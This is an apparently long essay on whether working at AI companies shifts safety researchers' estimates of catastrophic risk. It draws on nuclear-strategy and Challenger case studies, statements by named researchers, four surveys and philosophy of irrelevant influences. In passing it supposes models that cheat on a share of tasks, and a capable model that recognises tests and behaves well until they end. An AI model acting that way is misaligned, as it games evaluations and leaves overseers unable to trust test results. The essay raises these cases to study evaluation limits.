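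When she asked well-informed questions in plain English, the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. When she used their terms, they talked to her at length, but she could no longer express her own concerns. The closest term to "peace" was "strategic stability", which meant a balance between numbers and types of weapons, and anyone who said "peace" sounded like an activist. She could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn. Sometimes she reached what felt like a new insight, then realized that she had known it before she came.

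One of Cohn's examples shows how a correct calculation can leave out the main point. A commentator imagined a world in which each missile carries one warhead and it takes two warheads to destroy an enemy missile in its silo. An attacker who fires 1,000 missiles would destroy only 500, so the commentator concluded that the attacker "ends up worse off". That is true when counting only the missiles left. But Cohn points out that the country under attack has suffered something like a thousand nuclear explosions, while the attacker's homeland is untouched.

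Cohn's evidence is her own experience, and she had no comparison group. She was still a critic of nuclear policy when she left, but her fear and attention had changed. She doesn't report a probability of nuclear war for the start or end of the year. Fear also tends to fade when people discuss a frightening subject every day, whatever words they use. Other newcomers told her that they had stopped noticing the language and had come to think it wasn't the real problem. Cohn thought it would be a mistake to dismiss their first impressions, but their later view might have been right. She herself argues that blunter words would not have helped much, because the theories were about weapons and had no place for people.

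According to the summary in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals—Revisited* (Larkin, 2025), the argument is that the language let strategists put off grappling with the deadly consequences. Putting a question off could lower a risk estimate without anyone answering it. Suppose the researcher's 30% consists of 10 percentage points for dangers her team tests for, such as models that help people build weapons, and 20 points for vaguer ones, such as societies gradually handing over decisions to systems that nobody understands. (The numbers are invented, and the two kinds of catastrophe are assumed to be mutually exclusive.) Good test results then justify halving the first part, so her estimate should fall to 25%. But if her team talks only about what it can test, she may answer 5%, because only those dangers come to mind. No argument has persuaded her to drop the other 20 points, and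 she might put them back at once if someone reminded her.

Learning a technical vocabulary can also reduce fear for good reason. A newcomer may worry about "deception" until she learns to distinguish a model that states a falsehood by mistake from one that hides what it is doing, and finds that most of the alarming examples she had read about were mistakes. Cohn says she ended the year with questions she could never have asked from outside. But a question can stop bothering someone and start to look naive whether she has answered it or just no longer has a natural way to ask it.

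The vocabulary of AI safety is more direct than the nuclear strategists'. Its users talk openly about takeover and extinction, so a researcher who raises the worst outcome doesn't immediately sound like an amateur, though she may still get used to the idea. People in the field call the probability of catastrophe "p(doom)", which is partly a joke. Cohn noticed similar joking among analysts, who used the nickname "kneecap" for the plane from which the president was supposed to direct a nuclear war. Cohn thought that making fun of the idea let them discuss it seriously.

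### How Livermore's scientists came to trust the bomb

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied nuclear weapons designers, rather than the theorists Cohn had studied, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California. He moved there in 1987. In a 2008 interview with the physician and antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott, he said he lived with laboratory employees in three different houses over two years, went to church every Sunday and played on the lab's basketball and baseball teams. He couldn't watch the secret work itself, so his book *Nuclear Rites* (1996) relies on interviews, according to a review of the book on Danny Reviews.

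According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), a review of Gusterson's book, he regards the lab's nuclear tests as rites of passage as well as checks on designs. Designers competed for a place on the test schedule, and those who won one might work 70 or 80 hours a week before the test. It took place underground in Nevada, where they watched needles flicker on their instruments and later saw a crater form. Each success strengthened the scientists' shared assumption that competent people can control nuclear weapons, and they extended this confidence to the political and military setting in which governments might use them.

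Many of the scientists were quite sure that governments would always be too frightened to use a nuclear bomb, even though tests could only check whether it exploded as its designers predicted. One told Gusterson that he could never work on conventional weapons because it would be immoral, but was comfortable working on nuclear weapons because he was convinced they would never be used.

The scientists who held this view differed in their politics. Gusterson expected to find conservatives who feared communism, but he met Democrats as well as Republicans, and some of the scientists had taken part in the civil rights movement or protested against the Vietnam War. About three-quarters of those he interviewed were active Christians. Since their politics varied, they may have got their trust in deterrence from the lab. In a passage reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, an antinuclear organization,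 Gusterson writes that the lab "works on their beliefs and their vocabularies" and molds their fears.

Hiring and departures could also explain the agreement, because people who thought the weapons would be used had good reason not to apply. MIT Technology Review describes a scientist who was so terrified by an above-ground explosion that he wet himself, and who eventually gave up weapons work. But a former administrator quoted by Gusterson thought most employees had joined because they needed a job and had thought little about the morality of the work. If he was right, many of them arrived without firm views, and the lab could influence them more easily. This was only his impression, though, and he had quit to join the antinuclear movement.

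Gusterson's own opinions also changed. He had been an antinuclear activist until he debated a Livermore scientist at a high school and liked him. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* reported in 1996 that he now considered weapons work "important and honorable", but the sentence it quotes from his book attributes that view to the scientist. In 2008, he was still criticizing weapons scientists for assuming that current international politics would last forever. Getting to know weapons scientists seems to have changed his opinion of them more than his opinion of nuclear weapons.

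For an AI researcher, the closest parallel is a long run of safety tests that go as planned. She learns to predict how a model will behave and fixes problems when they appear, so she is right to become more confident about that kind of model under those conditions. Her confidence is less justified if it spreads to questions the tests don't cover, such as whether a much more capable system would behave the same way. She would find it hard to notice when this happens, because she feels competent throughout and is often right to feel that way.

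*Nuclear Rites* does not show whether the scientists' trust was mistaken. MIT Technology Review criticizes the book for not judging between the designers and their opponents. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, as one would expect if the scientists were right, but luck could also explain this if they were wrong.

### When a warning sign becomes normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in a joint of one of its booster rockets had failed, letting hot gas escape. Engineers had seen damage to these seals after several earlier flights, although the design allowed for none. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls what happened in those years the normalization of deviance, meaning that people come to accept departures from their own original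 standard as normal.

Vaughan describes a repeated sequence in which engineers noticed a sign of danger, formally acknowledged that the risk might be higher than they had thought, studied the evidence and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The shuttle then flew again. Engineers came to expect the damage they had accepted, so similar damage on the next flight alarmed them less. Vaughan argues that the people involved were mostly following the rules and sincerely believed the shuttle was safe enough to fly. But some engineers still had concerns the night before the Challenger launch. Those at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather, and its managers overruled them.

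A run of safe flights is some evidence that damage is less dangerous than feared, which makes it easy to conclude too much from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers think a damaged seal is equally likely to bring a 1% or a 10% chance of disaster on each flight. Five safe flights are about 0.62 times as likely if the 10% figure is right, (0.90/0.99)⁵, so the probability of that figure should fall from 50% to 38%. An honest engineer would become slightly less worried. If she stopped thinking of the damage as a problem, she would be going much further than five flights can justify, but she would still give the same reason, that earlier flights with the damage were safe.

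The standard can also move in small steps. Suppose a team accepts any test result no more than 10% worse than the last one it accepted. After eight rounds, it could be accepting results more than twice as bad as the original (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), although nobody approved a large change.

Vaughan started from a disaster, so we can't tell from her study alone how often organizations accept an oddity that turns out to be harmless. AI developers also have good reasons to change their standards, because a test that was demanding two years ago may be useless for a new model. The shuttle's engineers could compare the damage with a fixed design, but when a safety team replaces an old test with a new one, it may be hard to tell whether the standard has become stricter or looser.

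Livermore later went through a change of this sort. In the late 1980s, the lab insisted that it could not be sure its aging weapons would work unless it kept testing them. In an essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, Gusterson describes a May 1993 meeting at which the director of one of the weapons labs offered to find a way to keep the weapons reliable without tests, if the government gave the labs the same resources as before. Within a decade, he writes, Livermore had built an internal consensus that it could be sure of its weapons without testing them. Designers told him that their confidence rested on experiments, computer simulations and a high level of agreement with one another.

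Each of the usual explanations has some support here. The government paid for powerful lasers and supercomputers, which gave the scientists new evidence. The program that replaced testing began with $4.5 billion a year, so the labs had a financial reason to say that it worked. Some scientists may have kept their doubts to themselves. Turnover probably played a part too. MIT News reported in 1996 that older scientists still thought they had to explode bombs to test them, while younger ones were more willing to trust simulation for some purposes. Drift is also possible, because the designers relied on one another's agreement. A senior designer warned Gusterson in 1995 that an inexperienced designer with a computer code is like a drunk driver, wrongly sure of his own judgment.

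### Comparing a model with its worse predecessors

A participant in the 2026 discussion suggested one way standards might shift at AI developers. Staff often believe that the models they release are very well aligned, and the participant wrote that this may be because they have seen unreleased models that are much worse. The participant offered this as conjecture and gave no evidence that staff judge models this way.

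In a hypothetical case, an early version of a model cheats on 20% of difficult tasks, and after months of work the released version cheats on 2%. A researcher who has watched the rate fall may sincerely call the result well aligned. An outsider who has seen only the released version may find 2% alarming in a system that millions of people use. They agree on the facts, and the researcher would be right to call it the company's most aligned model so far. But she would be mistaken to treat the improvement as proof that 2% is low enough.

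A researcher who was honestly learning would start from the same comparison. She may know which change in training reduced the cheating, which could help her judge whether it is likely to come back. In that case she has better grounds for confidence than the outsider. But she would also feel relieved by the lower figure even if she didn't know why it had fallen. The comparison could also make her more worried, because the bad version came out of nearly the same training process, and she can see from it what the tests might be missing in the good one.

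Ellsberg had an experience of this kind during the Vietnam War. In March 1968, the New York Times revealed that the American commander in Vietnam had asked for 206,000 more troops. Members of Congress were shocked, which puzzled Ellsberg at first because the commander had made almost the same request the year before. Then he realized that the public had never heard any of the real requests. Years of reading secret documents had shaped his sense of what number was startling, and he noticed this only because he saw the leak shock people who had never seen such a number.

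## What AI company staff report and what surveys show

Several people who have worked at AI developers say that the job distorts safety researchers' judgment, sometimes including their own. Others stayed alarmed about AI risk while working there, or became more alarmed. Hardly any of them recorded a precise risk estimate before joining, so their accounts are better evidence of the pressures than of how far anyone's beliefs have moved. Surveys provide numbers, but each one covers a single point in time.

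### Leo Gao's list

Leo Gao of OpenAI made the bluntest claim in 2026, when he wrote that safety research epistemics at the companies are "extremely distorted". Epistemics here means the way people form beliefs and decide what to trust. He wanted researchers to take this into account when they choose where to work. When other people asked for examples, he gave six:

- Staff have an incentive to do work that makes models more capable or that the company can put in a product.
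- If an approach already works, they have an incentive not to think too hard about how it might eventually fail.
- They treat it as good for the company to go faster and win. Gao thinks Anthropic is especially bad at this.
- They trust what they can see much more than they trust abstract arguments.
- They can easily justify their work by the tiny changes it makes to something big, so they attempt less that is ambitious.
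- They overrate what people inside the companies know and underrate work done elsewhere.

The first two concern rewards, which could change what a researcher works on without changing what she believes. The third resembles the identification that Veltrop and de Haan measured among Dutch supervisors, and the last is close to Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger. The fourth is harder to classify. Someone who trusts only test results will tend to give low estimates of dangers that nobody can test yet, but preferring evidence to argument is also ordinary scientific caution. Gao himself thought that LessWrong, an online forum that has long debated AI risk, would benefit from a little more of that preference.

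As a sign of the distortion, Gao said that the median employee often underpredicts both progress in AI capabilities and alarming failures of alignment. This is the most useful part of his account because predictions can be checked. But he didn't publish any, and another participant replied that plenty of people outside the companies had underestimated capabilities too. The errors would be evidence that working at a developer distorts judgment only if staff underpredicted failures by more than equally well-informed people who work elsewhere.

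Gao also conceded that LessWrong distorts people's views in roughly the opposite direction. He advised spending time in both places and trying to correct for both, though he later said he considers LessWrong much closer to sane. Another participant distrusted this kind of advice, because people can easily see themselves as the sensible middle if they get to choose the two extremes.

Some participants wanted more detail because they thought a newcomer might not notice the distortion as it happened. Someone answered that this lack of awareness is what you would expect if Gao were right. But a newcomer would also notice nothing if he were wrong and there was no distortion. In a related discussion about how companies might filter out dissenters, one person sensibly warned that if a study found no such effect, a critic could always say the real mechanism was more indirect.

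### Joe Carlsmith's views before he joined

Joe Carlsmith recorded his views on AI risk before his new employer could influence them. In November 2025, he left the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design the character of its model Claude. He had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, working largely on AI risk. In a public statement, he said there was a double-digit probability that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He didn't think that anyone, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He had the impression that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the median person at Anthropic.

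Carlsmith listed ways the job might affect him, including that the company might be an echo chamber, since he thinks people readily absorb the views of those around them. He planned to stay in contact with people who disagree with one another about AI, and felt lucky to have already published his main views. But he declined to promise that he would learn nothing that brought him closer to his colleagues' opinions, a promise that would have ruled out justified changes of mind as well as drift. He declined because he saw no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions in advance.

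His statement is a better baseline than almost any other researcher has left, but it is imprecise because "double-digit" covers everything from 10% to 99%. If he privately started at 60% and fell to 12%, he could truthfully repeat the same sentence. He would have moved by 2.4 in log-odds, compared with 1.35 for the hypothetical researcher who fell from 30% to 10%. His comparison with his colleagues may be more sensitive to change. If he one day no longer considers himself more worried than the median employee, then his views or theirs have changed, or his first impression of them was wrong.

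He also agreed with Anthropic that it must approve what he writes about his work there, but that he can write freely about AI in general if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. This should make his later writing easier to interpret, because a softer tone about AI risk could not simply be the result of a company rule. He acknowledged that informal pressure might still affect what he says, and that he might be too busy to write.

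### Shares or friends

In reply to Carlsmith's statement, one reader asked why someone who would help shape Claude felt comfortable taking shares in Anthropic, since he might have to conclude that its next model was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but he planned to accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it.

Another Anthropic employee, who also owns shares, thought the shares had very little effect on their judgment. This person had argued inside the company for measures that would cost it money, and could not remember ever thinking about the shares while doing so. They thought many other things biased them, including their social environment, a stable and prestigious job, the wish not to hurt people's feelings or say something wrong by accident, and the pleasure of being in the know. They felt quite sure that the shares accounted for a tiny fraction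 of their total bias.

A reader objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so never thinking about the money is weak evidence that it has no effect. The employee accepted that outsiders might reasonably think so. The same objection applies to social pressures, because someone who can name five of them may still not know how strong each is. It would also be more embarrassing to admit that money has swayed you than that you like your colleagues. The employee's ranking is therefore a reason to take social influence seriously, but it doesn't show that social influence matters more than money.

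Another commenter recalled an earlier argument that having all your friends and colleagues believe something probably compromises your judgment more than owning shares does. The commenter thought this might be true, but said people at AI companies should both refuse the shares and have an explicit plan for handling their colleagues' influence. They said people who are pessimistic about AI need a plan too.

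### What people did at the time

Memories of an earlier opinion are unreliable, especially if the person has since changed sides. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, includes a small piece of evidence from the time. While writing it, he reread an old post on whether people worried about AI should criticize the companies more openly, and found that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he did so because he feared the community would alienate OpenAI. He now says he is horrified at how sycophantic he was.

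The vote shows that he wanted to protect relations with the company, not that he thought AI was any safer. He doesn't say whether he was working at OpenAI when he cast it. If he wasn't, then a company can affect the behavior of people who don't work for it.

Most of the essay deals with a different belief, about what counts as safety research. The researcher recalls a colleague explaining that WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, was an alignment project, roughly because a model would be more honest if it could look things up. This argument persuaded several researchers who cared about alignment to work on it. The essay describes WebGPT as the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose release brought many billions of dollars into AI development. It argues that people can nearly always find a story in which their project makes the world safer, and that this kind of motivated reasoning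 was extreme inside the companies. The researcher suspects several motives, including a need to feel important and a desire for money, prestige and power.

If he is right, a researcher could keep her original 30% risk estimate for years while gradually changing her mind about which work reduces the risk. Her estimate would show no belief drift, even though the company had changed what she works on. But the account comes from someone who now strongly disapproves of how the field behaved, and some of the colleagues he describes might say the projects were reasonable bets at the time.

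A company can control what its researchers say about risk. Someone who worked in the communications and policy department at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) from 2018 remembers the department steering researchers towards dismissing questions about existential risk from AI as science-fiction alarmism. Researchers were then to say that DeepMind's systems would be safe by design and turn to benefits in areas such as health and climate. Changing this took months of internal lobbying. According to this account, the resistance came from middle managers, not senior leadership, because they didn't know enough about the technology to find the danger plausible.

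The public statements of DeepMind's researchers in those years understated how worried some of them were. Some researchers may also have come to believe the line after repeating it often enough, but the account doesn't mention this. It does mention that support for safety work later became a sign of status at the company, which might have put some pressure on new researchers to sound more worried than they were.

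### Alarm that survived the job, or grew there

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, is the best-known example of someone whose alarm grew while he worked at AI developers. He worked on pretraining rather than safety research. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, images and code. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he had read at school about the danger of rogue AI, years before he joined OpenAI in 2023. A former colleague there remembers him as a normal researcher with typical concerns. A friend who thought pretraining might be dangerous for the world once tried unsuccessfully to talk him out of working on it.

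The reasons Coxon gave for his growing concern sound like evidence. Models had advanced in mathematics much faster than he expected. He had assumed that governments would coordinate to slow development if necessary, and he no longer thought the industry was on track to stop its race. Money doesn't explain his warning very well. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he gave up his equity to leave, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* adds that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have begun to vest. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about what it would do as the pressure increased.

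However, his colleagues may also have influenced him. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him as saying that he had heard the phrases "endgame" and "crunch time" inside Anthropic, where people agreed that the next year or two would be critical for humanity. He spent four months among colleagues who talked like this and left with a warning that the decisive years had arrived. His beliefs may have drifted towards greater alarm, or he may equally have learned from well-informed people. His case counts against the idea that AI developers always make their staff calmer, but it can't show that he was free of social influence.

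Coxon also compared the two companies in his resignation post, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* quotes. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed they must get to superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly. If he is right, a survey of risk estimates could miss the main effect of working at Anthropic. A newcomer might keep her 30% risk estimate and come to share her colleagues' belief that the company should race, which is the third item on Gao's list.

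Many executives and senior researchers, he added, speak carefully to the press but express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly backed Coxon, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also said current models were not an extinction threat. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that many people treated his post, which came a few weeks before the company was due to sell shares to the public, as a terrible blunder or as calculated marketing.

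Hubinger shows that someone can hold a senior safety job at a developer and still consider extinction a serious possibility. His estimate of "more than 10%" doesn't show whether his view has drifted, because it would be a rise if he put the chance at 5% when he arrived but might be a large fall if he put it at 40%.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August 2026 and later warned that humanity might not survive the race to build machines smarter than people. He and Coxon, who resigned within weeks of each other, have known each other since they were teenagers and may have reached the same conclusion independently or discussed it. They had been teammates at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and three of the team's six members went on to work for AI developers. The public record is lopsided because people who leave in alarm attract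 attention, while those who stay and feel reassured have little reason to announce it. None of the staff described here says that their estimate of the risk fell and explains which evidence lowered it.

### Paul Christiano returns to OpenAI

Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and joined the board of its nonprofit in September 2026. *What just happened?* criticizes his first period there. Its author could not find any public criticism of OpenAI that Christiano made while working there, but understands that Christiano privately opposed the company's push to build bigger language models.

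Christiano was much more outspoken when he returned to OpenAI as a board member. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he now sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. His reasons are the recent progress in capabilities and the continuing difficulty of alignment. The word "now" suggests that his concern had grown, and he was not an OpenAI employee at the time. Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, describes him as a technology adviser to the US government.

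Christiano wrote his statement as he was taking up his new role, so it isn't an example of alarm from someone already inside a company. Like Carlsmith's, it records what he believed before the role could affect him, and its value will depend on what he says in a few years. It is less precise than Carlsmith's because he attaches no number to "meaningful risk". He sits on the committee that oversees safety and security, which makes his position closer to a bank supervisor's than an employee's. He asked the public to judge AI developers by behavior and results that outsiders can verify, and people who did so would have less need to know whether his beliefs had drifted.

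### Four surveys

Surveys can include people who would never write a resignation post. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, ran an early survey of people working on long-term AI risk (*“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, 2021). Field (2025) surveyed a wider group, mostly academics, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* In February 2026, the organizers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk surveyed its attendees. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) reports on a much larger international survey by University College London.

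| Survey | Question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, 2021 | How likely is it that the future will be drastically worse because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended? | 44 of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk | Median 30%, average about 40% |
| Field, 2025 | Do you agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated? (1 to 5) | 111 AI experts, about 10% of those emailed | Average 3.13, close to neutral |
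| Summit, 2026 | How likely is human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100? | 59 people attending | Median 25%, average 34% |
| Karanam | What worries you most about AI? | 3,718 AI researchers | 3.4% named existential risk |

Bensinger's survey is now mainly of historical interest. He sent it to OpenAI, DeepMind, several research groups and people who had recently left OpenAI, so he could have compared current staff with former staff and outsiders. But only 27 of the 44 respondents gave an affiliation, and none of them chose DeepMind. He showed affiliations as colors on a chart and did not report averages for each employer, though the groups were too small for a firm comparison anyway.

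Bensinger had predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would see more than a 10% chance of disaster from unsolved technical safety problems. Of the 19 survey respondents who best fit that description, 11 (58%) did. He thought that the field had probably changed since 2017 and that his prediction might have been too confident. Even if the field did change, the survey can't show whether individual researchers became less worried or new researchers were already less worried when they joined.

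Many respondents also commented that their numbers were unstable. One answered 50% to the question in the table, then explained that on the most plausible narrow reading the answer would be more like 15%. That is a difference of 1.73 in log-odds, more than the change in the hypothetical researcher who went from 30% to 10%. A safety researcher who joins a company and learns to use words such as "intended" more narrowly could therefore report a much lower number without being any less worried.

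### Academia, industry and safety researchers

Field grouped experts by their type of work, so his survey seems more useful for studying employers. Safety researchers strongly disagreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 out of 5. Academics averaged 3.27, and industry staff were slightly more dismissive of the risks at 3.57. More than a third of industry staff wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) as fast as possible, compared with under a quarter of academics. Field defines AGI as AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists.

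Field's respondents included ten safety researchers and eighteen people from industry, but probably only seven and fourteen of them answered the questions behind these figures; the rest apparently skipped them. Every average he reports for the safety researchers is a multiple of 1/7 (1.57 is 11/7, for example), and every industry average is a multiple of 1/14. With groups that small, chance alone could easily produce the 0.3-point gap between academics and industry.

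Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the same fellowship at Cambridge, which people presumably apply to because they are already concerned about AI. A safety researcher at a developer could have chosen either "safety" or "industry" as her category. The results don't include the comparison that matters for drift, between safety researchers at developers and similar ones elsewhere.

Field also found that the least concerned experts knew least about the ideas behind AI safety. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things, such as their own survival. Field concludes that people who want to communicate about AI safety should start by explaining the concepts. Learning these concepts may make experts more worried, but worried people also have more reason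 to read about them. Knowing the vocabulary may also just reflect time spent with people who are already alarmed.

The summit's organizers warned that their sample probably leans towards people who had already decided that these risks deserve attention. One critic complained that the organizers had chosen guests partly for their agreement with a particular set of ideas, and had then given them influential memos to read before polling them. One organizer replied that attendees had voted on which memos to promote, and that many had probably answered the poll before reading them. The published results don't separate company staff from everyone else.

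The summit's median of 25% is close to Bensinger's 30% from five years earlier, but this doesn't show that researchers' views were stable, because the questions differed and mostly different people answered them. Some researchers could also have become much more worried and others much less without changing the median.

Karanam's survey is the only one of the four large enough to compare academia with industry, and she reports that similar shares of each named existential risk. She takes the low overall figure as a correction to media stories about AI researchers who fear extinction. However, she asked about people's greatest worry, and a researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction might still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Another 4% named alignment or the control of AI. When the research group AI Impacts asked for probabilities in a survey, roughly 40% of respondents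 put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%, according to Field.

Only about 126 of Karanam's respondents named existential risk, and she gives no separate figures for industry. If a fifth of all respondents, or 744 people, worked in industry (an invented share) and their true rate was the same 3.4%, chance alone could easily produce an observed rate anywhere from about 2% to 5%. A moderate difference between academia and industry could therefore go unnoticed. "Industry" also includes everyone who does AI research for a business, few of whom work on safety at a frontier developer.

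### Why one survey can't show drift

If safety researchers at developers were less worried than those at universities, even a perfect comparison on a single date could not show why. Drift, learning, hiring and departures could each explain the gap, or university researchers could have drifted toward greater worry.

Equal averages are no more informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who join developers start out more worried than other researchers (40% compared with 25%) and then drift down to 25%. A survey taken after that would find no difference. Karanam's result is compatible with both this kind of drift and no drift.

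A survey of the same researchers before and after they joined a developer would give better evidence, but none appears to have been published. Field asked his respondents some questions twice, but only a few minutes apart, before and after they read a short passage about AI. Bensinger could perhaps have surveyed his respondents again, since he had their names and removed them only for publication. When a reader asked whether he planned more surveys of this kind, he said the survey was a one-off.

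## Telling drift from learning, and how far to discount an insider's verdict

When a researcher's risk estimate falls from 30% to 10% after she joins an AI developer, an outsider who hears about it has to decide whether to lower his own. She may not know whether she has learned something or drifted, and she can't show him most of what she has seen.

### What she can see from inside

The first reason to trust the insider is her access. She has used models months before the public, along with some that the company never released, so she may know whether a worrying behavior grows or fades as models become more capable. She also knows how the company trained them. When a model passes an honesty test, an outsider can't tell whether it is honest or was trained on similar questions, but she can check the training data.

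She also knows about the attacks that failed. Outsiders mostly hear about successful attempts to make a model misbehave, because failures are less interesting to report. Three published successes might come from 30 attempts or from 3,000, and three in 30 would be far more alarming. An outsider who used to agree with her and trusts her reasoning can think of her as himself with two more years of evidence, so it would be odd for him to prefer his own estimate to hers.

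The size of the change is another point in her favor. Going from 30% to 10% is a drop of 1.35 in log-odds, almost ten times the shift that one round of debating produced in the tournament experiments. The college roommates and the European Commission officials also changed little overall. If social influence is usually that weak, it probably can't explain most of her drop. This argument is limited, though, because those studies measured other beliefs and small shifts can add up over two years.

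The case against her starts with her evidence, which covers only part of the question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her original 30% was a 60% chance that some future system will have dangerous aims, multiplied by a 50% chance that nobody will stop it in time. Two years of good test results might justify halving the first number, which would bring her estimate to 15%. To reach 10%, she must also have cut the second number to about 33%. That number depends on governments and rival companies, and she may know little more about them than a careful newspaper reader does.

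Failed attacks are reassuring only if some of them would probably have succeeded against a dangerous model. A hundred attempts by people who share the same ideas about what could go wrong may amount to only a few different attempts. A capable model might also recognize a test and behave well until it is over.

Having more evidence also gives her more to interpret. Suppose she reads 200 unpublished results that are balanced overall, and treats each one as half a percent more reassuring than it is. Nobody could detect an error that small in a single result. Together, the errors multiply her odds of catastrophe by 0.37 (0.995^200), which lowers her probability from 30% to about 14%. A researcher with no access to the results couldn't have made this mistake.

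So her calm deserves the most weight on questions her tests address directly, such as whether a current model cheats, and much less on how a far more capable system would behave or what competitors will do. A single number for the chance of catastrophe combines her judgments on all of these questions.

### Oxford or Harvard

Philosophers have argued for decades about what people should do when they discover that their surroundings shaped a belief. In 1961, G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those from Harvard tended to reject it. (Analytic statements, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", are true because of what their words mean, and synthetic statements are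 true because of how the world is.) Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that, in some sense, he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford. This disturbed him, since going to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) defines an irrelevant influence as something that has affected a person's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Such influences have affected everyone's beliefs. Some are plainly a reason for doubt, but if they were always a reason to give a belief up, hardly anyone could keep any beliefs.

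A belief can be explained without being discredited. Roger White's *You just believe that because* opens with someone who believes that a friend's new baby is a boy. The believer remembers that the baby's name is Owen, and this memory can help explain the belief as well as support it. A colleague's opinion can do the same for a safety researcher's belief if the colleague knows something the researcher doesn't.

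The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought Cohen's kind of discovery should change nothing. In his view, someone who has good reasons for a belief can count himself lucky that his upbringing led him to it. Vavova answers with the case of someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe Portland is the capital of Maine. Learning this should shake her confidence as much as reading in an atlas that the capital is Augusta, even though the hypnosis has nothing to do with Maine.

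White thinks these worries are really about disagreement, and that Cohen is uneasy because intelligent people at Harvard disagree with him, or would if Harvard had any graduate students. Vavova replies that people can have reason to doubt themselves even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed the whole population, the lack of dissent would not be reassuring. Similarly, a safety team whose members all say 5% can't treat their agreement as proof that nothing has distorted their judgment.

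Another way to reduce the problem is to accept that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational response. Schoenfield (2014) argues in *Permission to Believe* that certain worries about beliefs that came from one's school or community then disappear. If 30% and 10% are both reasonable readings of the evidence, a researcher who moves from one to the other hasn't become irrational. But Vavova points out that people can still break their own standards, and that Schoenfield herself thinks Cohen may have reason to suspect he did. A researcher might have believed when she joined that good behavior in today's models is weak evidence about much more capable ones. If she now relies on that behavior and can't say what changed her mind, she has a reason to worry even if a reasonable person could estimate 10%.

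### When a possible bias becomes a probable one

Vavova's own answer relies on an imaginary experiment. A volunteer watches a short video, reads some data about pet therapy for elderly patients, becomes convinced that the therapy works, and buys her grandmother a puppy on the way home. The experimenters later tell her that half the volunteers saw hidden images in the video that made them find the data compelling, whatever its quality. They won't tell her which half she was in.

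She can't reasonably reply that pet therapy does work, so she must have been lucky enough to read the data correctly, because that would use the belief in question as evidence for itself. The experimenter could say that she was lucky not to be primed, because she has no particular reason to think anyone showed her hidden images. But the volunteer has a 50% chance of having seen them.

Vavova makes the same contrast with a friend who remarks that you might both be brains in vats, fed false experiences. You can ignore this, because a bare possibility of error is always present. You should be more concerned if he confesses that he flipped a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in a vat, because he has now given you evidence that error is likely.

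Her rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. "Independent" means setting aside the belief itself and the arguments and evidence that led to it. Cohen thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good at training philosophers. Assuming there is a right answer about the distinction, one of the two schools was misleading its students, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. So he should have become less confident. If he had known that Harvard's leading professor was charismatic and Oxford's was dull, he could reasonably have suspected that Harvard's students were more likely to have been swayed by their professor's personality, and kept his belief.

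Vavova rejects a stricter rule, under which people must give up any belief whose reliability they can't establish independently. If all of someone's other beliefs rested on the one in question, she would have nothing left to check it with, and the rule would make her give up everything. For the same reason, a critic who wants to discredit an insider's calm needs evidence that capture is likely in her position, not merely possible.

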